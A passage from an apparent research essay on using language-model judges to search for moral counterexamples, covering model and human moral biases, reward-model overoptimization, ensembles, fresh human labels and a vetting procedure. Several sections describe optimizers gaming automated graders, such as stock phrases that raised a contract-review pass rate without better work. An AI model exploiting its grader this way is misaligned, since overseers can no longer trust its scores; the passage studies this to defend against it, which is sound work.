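Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, dispute whether such results show moral preferences at all. They reproduced Takemoto's findings for Llama 2 almost exactly, then changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Nearly all of the model's apparent preferences reversed, and it almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. They also found that Takemoto's scenarios spread features such as age unevenly across the two labels, so a model that merely favors one label can seem to favor the young or the old. With balanced scenarios, some models chose roughly at random on several features.

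The study of 52 models followed the earlier method and prompts, so the objection probably applies to it too. The objection most weakens findings about small models and weak preferences. GPT-4's preference for saving humans over pets is probably real, because a preference for one label could produce a value above 0.9 only if that label coincided almost perfectly with a feature of the scenarios.

Other evidence on animals points the opposite way. In *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals*, most models scored between 1.8 and 3.3 on a seven-point questionnaire about giving animals less moral weight because of their species, compared with about 3.6 for 1,122 people in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 scored lowest and Llama 4 Maverick highest. The table covers different models, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But a model can express egalitarian attitudes on a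 questionnaire without applying them when it has to choose, and a search depends only on its verdicts on cases. Philosophers also disagree about whether giving humans priority is a bias.

### Do models and people react to the same features?

A model that amplifies a human bias should react to the same features of a case as people do, but more strongly. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) seems to have found this. It compared 30 people with two models from the GPT-3.5 family on dilemmas where the agent harms someone either directly, as by pushing a man off a footbridge, or less personally, as by diverting a trolley. People endorsed the less personal acts more often, with an effect size of d = 0.69, compared with 2.23 and 12.11 for the two models.

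These numbers may exaggerate the difference between models and people. The effect size d divides the average difference by the spread among respondents. Repeated answers from one model vary much less than answers from different people, so d can be very large even when the difference in endorsement is ordinary. Garcia and colleagues suggest that training toward socially accepted answers had made the newer model's outputs less varied. Both models are also years out of date. Pushing a man and pulling a lever are different acts rather than two descriptions of one act, so reacting to them differently isn't clearly a mistake in people or models.

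Comparing individual scenarios is a better test of whether a model compounds human biases. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took dilemmas where someone could break a moral rule and wrote up to three variations of each. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the suffering vividly, and a third replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. They tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas and surveyed 132 people on 20 of them.

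All three changes made people and nearly all models more willing to break the rule. People's willingness rose most when the person affected was close to them (12.2 percentage points), followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and explicit benefits (8.3), whereas most models responded most to explicit benefits. If the models were amplifying human reactions, the scenarios that moved people most should also have moved the models most. Sauter and Schirmer list the best-aligned model from each of six providers, based on its agreement with people on the unaltered dilemmas and the similarity of its shifts to theirs. Even for these six, the correlations between the models' shifts and people's ranged from −0.12 to 0.61. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the unaltered dilemmas, the highest share of the six, but its correlations were only 0.28 to 0.50.

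This is some evidence against simple multiplication of human biases, though the human data are noisy. If the 132 people were spread evenly over the original and the three variations, about 33 read each version. The share who would break the rule then has a standard error of around 9 percentage points, about as large as the shifts. Noise of that size would lower the correlations even for a model that reacted exactly as people do. Many people also think they owe more to their own family than to strangers, so a model that reacts less to family ties may be ignoring a real reason rather than resisting a bias.

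### Models from 2026

The evidence on newer models mostly concerns how stable their verdicts are, not how biased they are relative to people. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared quick answers with answers after extended reasoning in five model families. Reasoning changed 9% of verdicts for Qwen3.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 6% for GPT-5.5, and 1% each for Claude and Gemini. In all five, it changed the ethical framework the model cited more often than the verdict itself. Reasoning therefore does little to correct any biases in the quick answers, unless those biases affect few cases. Each verdict was the majority of only three samples, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

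Wording can have much larger effects. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), models allocated medical care between two people and received new information about wealth, race or caregiving, in either neutral or morally charged language. With charged language, GPT-5-mini changed its choice almost every time. GPT-5.2 changed its choice twice as often when the language about wealth was charged, but charged language about caregiving made almost no difference to it. Charged information about race shifted all four models further toward one of the two people than neutral information did. As with the loaded wording in Fitzgerald's edited stories, some of this sensitivity may be human bias that the models predict correctly, and a human panel would not catch that part.

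## Which safeguards help, and against which errors?

Most safeguards that researchers have measured target model error. They come from work on reward models, where the human label counts as correct, so most of them don't address human bias. A search for moral counterexamples also needs safeguards against human bias, but there is less evidence for those.

### Selecting less hard

Stopping early is the easiest remedy. Aouad and colleagues argue that the optimization budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons behind the proxy, but that rule doesn't determine where to stop with a particular judge. To find that point, a searcher can have people rate a few selected cases at n = 10, 100 and 1,000, and stop when their ratings no longer rise. The turning point may differ between principles, so each needs its own check.

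Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a selection rule that depends less on stopping at the right n. When n is large, best-of-n returns almost nothing but the highest-scoring candidates. Their "pessimistic" rule takes the original probability of a candidate with score r and multiplies it by

max{(r − λ)/β, 0}.

The searcher chooses β, and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rule never returns a candidate that scores below λ, and the chance of returning any other candidate rises only in proportion to how far its score exceeds λ. A larger β spreads the selection more widely.

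Suppose that 1% of scenarios have a conflict score of 4, 9% have a score of 3, and the rest score 0. Best-of-1,000 will almost certainly return a 4. With β = 0.2, λ is 1.1, and the pessimistic rule returns a 3 about 85% of the time. If 30% of the 3s but only 10% of the 4s are real counterexamples, the rule returns a real one 27% of the time, compared with 10% for best-of-1,000. If the shares are swapped, the figures are 13% for the rule and 30% for best-of-1,000. The rule therefore helps when the judge is least reliable at the top of its scale, but it finds fewer real counterexamples than best-of-1,000 when the judge is reliable there.

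It also limits the judge's average error on the selected cases. That error is at most √C times the judge's root-mean-square error over everything the generator produces, where C is the average factor by which selection raises the probability of the cases it returns. In the example, C is 100 for a rule that returns only 4s and about 10 for the pessimistic rule. If the judge's root-mean-square error is half a point, its average error could reach 5 points among the 4s but only about 1.6 points under the pessimistic rule.

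Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic rule on school mathematics problems. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered a small language model's accuracy by 5.6% compared with no selection. The pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the two largest reward models, best-of-8,192 did about as well as the pessimistic rule or slightly better. Huang and colleagues report their rule's results at the best β but did not tune n for best-of-n, so the comparison favors their rule.

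Milder selection can reduce human bias as well as model error, because a large, rare error affects selection the same way whatever its source. In the earlier example of a rule of thumb that misfires in 1% of cases, lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 raised the average considered score from 1.3 to 1.8. But milder selection doesn't identify which of the remaining cases are biased.

### Several judges

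If judges make different mistakes, disagreement between their scores can reveal an output that exploits only one of them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

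Suppose four of five moral judges misread the nurse's case and give it a conflict score of 3.8, while the fifth gives it −1. The average is 2.8, which is higher than the minister's 2.7. Subtracting half the variance lowers the nurse's score to 1.0, and using the lowest score instead of the average lowers it to −1. Using the lowest score is enough to reject a false case as long as one judge gets it right.

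In best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, Coste and colleagues found no overoptimization when they used the lowest score or the variance penalty. The plain average led to overoptimization when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. All three methods improved the final gold score compared with a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which lowered its performance considerably. The gold standard was itself a model with 7 billion parameters, so these results don't show whether the methods help against errors that it shares with the smaller proxies.

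*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports less optimistic results for reward models trained on human preferences. The models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining picked different outputs as the best of 16 more than half the time. Combining models with different pretraining helped most. Summaries selected by a single reward model beat unselected ones 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models that shared their pretraining and 90% for five that did not. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences picked the winners, which may have inflated all three figures.

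Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the lowest of several judges' scores generally worked worse than the alternatives, though it was slightly better than averaging for their smaller summarization judges. They tested at most 64 candidates, while Coste and colleagues tested up to 12,500. A single large overestimate is more likely to determine which candidate is chosen when there are more of them, which may explain why using the lowest score helped more in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

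Adding judges to an ensemble doesn't help when they all make the same mistake. In reinforcement learning for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the training data to about 50%, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble's members disagree usefully about borderline cases but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data, which is where a search for strange moral cases starts.

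Requiring several judges to agree removes fewer false alarms when the judges share errors. In the earlier example, one judge flagged 90 of 100 real counterexamples and about 500 false ones. If five judges must agree, and a fifth of those false alarms fool all five while the rest are independent errors, about 59 real cases and 100 false ones remain. The share of real cases rises from 15% to 37%, and better judges of the same kind could raise it further only by sharing fewer errors. The search also loses a third of the real cases that the single judge found, because any one of the five can reject a case.

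No vote among accurate judges will remove the minister. If all five predict human reactions well, all five will condemn him.

### Fresh human labels

Reward models usually learn from the outputs of an unoptimized model, few of which deserve a high score. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) says this is why reward models' high scores can become unreliable, and describes repeated rounds of human labeling as effective but expensive.

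Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a small policy against a reward model, had a gold model label pairs of the new policy's answers, retrained the reward model and repeated the process. Overoptimization tended to shrink over the four rounds, but the gains diminished after the third, and a little remained after the fourth with every method they tried. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than the other ways of combining them. Restarting the policy from its original version each time was safer, because policies that carried over earlier training often failed to recover from early overoptimization. For a counterexample search, this suggests keeping every old label and not letting the generator learn from its earlier finds.

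A searcher can use human labels to throw out false cases without retraining anything. Five judges passed 59 real and 100 false cases. If human readers accept 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones, 91% of the accepted cases are real. That share falls to 51% if the false cases that fool five judges also fool half the readers.

The panel's ratings also need a check. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 25 people's ratings has a standard error of 0.4. If all 20 cases are equally good, the highest of their 20 averages is expected to exceed its true value by about 0.75 points. A second panel that rates only the winning case removes this inflation but not human bias, which the new raters are likely to share.

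### Better prompts and plainer wording

Rewriting the judge's instructions seems like an easy way to reduce model error. The table shows the six rounds of revision in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, where the judge scored code repositories from 1 to 5.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement with reference labels | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 46.3% | 0.67 |
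| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for another kind of leak | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of advice about what to value made no clear difference. Agreement improved only when the judge had to write its explanation before its score. Even then, the judge agreed with the labels on only three more repositories than in the first round, and each prompt ran only once. Senior engineers had scored 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model calibrated on their scores had labeled the other 39. On the small subset that the developers used for tuning, agreement reached 80%.

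More instructions may not correct some of the judge's mistakes. In one case, the judge detected that a program silently discarded all its errors, but praised this as defensive programming. Likewise, telling a moral judge to pay closer attention would do little if it already detects the relevant fact but weighs it wrongly.

The same developers include test cases that a system can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score reveals cheating. A moral search could similarly include innocent acts described in alarming language, such as the nurse's, among the generated scenarios. The share that the judge flags would show how often such wording misleads it.

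Rewording tests use the same weakness to screen individual cases. Someone other than the generator rewrites the scenario several times with the same facts, including once in flat, neutral language. The searcher then keeps the lowest conflict score, whereas the search over wordings described earlier kept the highest. If each description had an independent 5% chance of misleading the judge, all five descriptions in a set would mislead it about three times in ten million. The real figure would be far higher, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdict flips cluster in certain posts. Their flip rates show that wording matters to current judges, but not how many false counterexamples a rewording test would remove.

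The test can also reject a good case if a rewrite drops a relevant fact, such as the visitor's refusal to donate. Dropping the fact changes the case, so a person has to compare the facts in each version.

### Measures against human bias

Counterbalancing means showing cases in different orders to different people and averaging their ratings. This stops a case from gaining an advantage from its neighbors, but the average may not be closer to considered judgment than the rating from any single order. For a counterexample search, it is simpler to give each person only one of the selected cases, mixed in random order with ordinary acts.

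Paired framings describe the same facts in opposite terms, such as lives saved and lives lost. Separate groups rate the two versions, and the searcher uses the lower of the two conflict scores. A single choice of words typically moves an average rating by 0.4 to 1 point, so a case that scores 3.4 in its harsher version should still score well above 2 in the milder one. If the verdict reverses between versions, the case is on the list because of its wording.

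Another option is to show both versions to the same person and ask for one verdict. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong showed people both versions, but to measure how often they changed their minds rather than to help them reach a better answer. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment, first reading a similar problem in the opposite frame weakened the framing effect. People may have corrected themselves, or the first frame may have kept influencing their answers.

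Reflection has the weakest record of these measures. In the same experiment, the effects of order and wording were no smaller among participants who had to reflect. This casts doubt on any procedure that treats a reflective answer as a considered judgment. However, a 15-second delay is a mild form of reflection, and the experiment didn't test days of discussion or a warning about one specific bias.

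Asking about features instead of whole cases may work better. The searcher changes one feature, measures how much the verdict changes, and asks other people whether that feature should matter. Their judgments of relevance may resist framing effects, as in the study that Dabbagh discusses. But stable answers can still be wrong, and people who disagree about the distinction between doing and allowing harm will also disagree about whether it is relevant.

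### Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

A judge that gives good reasons might be more useful than one that predicts verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. All but one looked at verdicts, and 75% compared the models' answers with some reference standard. Only 48% asked for justifications, and 15% assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference.

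Snoswell and colleagues argue that many moral questions have several reasonable answers, so matching a single reference answer is the wrong goal. They want researchers to assess the quality of a model's reasoning, its consistency, and its steerability, meaning how well it can adopt a different moral outlook on request. They also object that nearly all test scenarios come with the morally relevant facts already picked out, so the tests don't show whether a model would notice those facts among many ordinary details.

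This proposal addresses an error that testing accuracy against raw human verdicts can't, because such a test rewards a judge for condemning the minister. If the judge must also explain itself and mentions the girl's photograph, a reader can see what is wrong with the verdict. Reasonableness matters too, because a case on which reasonable people disagree is weak evidence against a principle, even if its average rating is low. A searcher could use steerability to check whether an act looks wrong from several moral outlooks, but could also use it to push the judge toward whichever verdict makes a good headline.

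The main objection is that a search can exploit a score for reasoning just as it exploits a score for verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a system that reviewed contracts and had to explain each finding. A model checked these explanations against those of human reviewers. An automatic optimizer learned to open every explanation with stock phrases that made it more likely to pass. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system got no better at finding faulty clauses. In another case, the checker failed a sound explanation for lacking an expected phrase. That is a serious problem in ethics, where people can defend the same verdict on different grounds. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' model likewise drifted toward "must" and "should" when it trained on its own ratings of moral arguments.

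The contract example comes from one company's system, and matching a reference explanation is a cruder test than Snoswell and colleagues have in mind. But any automatic score for reasonableness would still come from a judge with biases, so explanations are safer as a source of hypotheses than as something to maximize. If a judge's explanation for condemning the surgeon is that the visitor didn't consent, the searcher can add consent and see whether the rating changes, a test that polished wording doesn't help an explanation pass.

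### From a flagged scenario to a counterexample worth publishing

These measures fit into a short procedure, with the cheapest checks first.

| Step | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that the principle gives the stated verdict on the case as written | Cases outside the principle's scope | Any mistaken verdict on the act |
| 2. Have several unrelated judges rate plain rewordings, and keep the lowest conflict score | Model errors that depend on one judge or one wording | Errors that all the judges share, and human bias |
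| 3. Have new people rate the case and answer questions about its facts | Most remaining model errors, and misread cases | Bias that the raters share |
| 4. Vary the framing and the suspected features one at a time, with separate groups | Verdicts that depend on those changes | Biases that nobody thought to test |
| 5. Ask whether the feature behind the verdict matters morally | Strong reactions to irrelevant features | Disagreements between moral theories |
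| 6. Have a second panel rate the final version | Scores inflated by choosing the best of many | Bias that both panels share |

When the procedure is applied to the best-outcome principle, step 2 should remove the nurse's case, because the description "A nurse cut the power and put out a fire with a colleague's coat, and everyone survived" contains nothing to condemn. Even if every judge condemned her, the people in step 3 would not.

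The minister's case passes the first three steps, because the principle permits his choice and people do condemn it. Suppose that in step 4 his rating rises from −2.5 to +0.6 when the girl's name and photograph are removed. Few people would defend that difference in step 5, so the searcher should drop the case. But the money was also meant for her operation. If the rating had risen only when the money was not yet assigned to anyone, the verdict would depend on a broken commitment, which many people think matters. Changing both features at once would not show which one raised the rating.

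The transplant case needs to stipulate full recovery and secrecy in step 1, since the principle may not permit the killing without them. In step 3, the searcher should report separately on raters who didn't believe the secret would hold. In step 4, the searcher can replace the scalpel with a machine the surgeon starts from another room. If the rating moves only from −3.4 to −2.9, physical contact explains little of the condemnation. Most of it must then come from something else, probably the killing of one person to use his body for others.

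Step 5 can't settle whether that feature matters, because moral theories disagree about it. The case is still worth publishing, with the claim that the principle conflicts with a verdict that survived these particular changes. The report should give the ratings for every version, the number of scenarios the search generated, how it selected them and how many failed at each step. Failed cases should not go back to the generator with the reasons for their rejection. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* warns that each such retry gives an optimizer more information about what its grader will accept.
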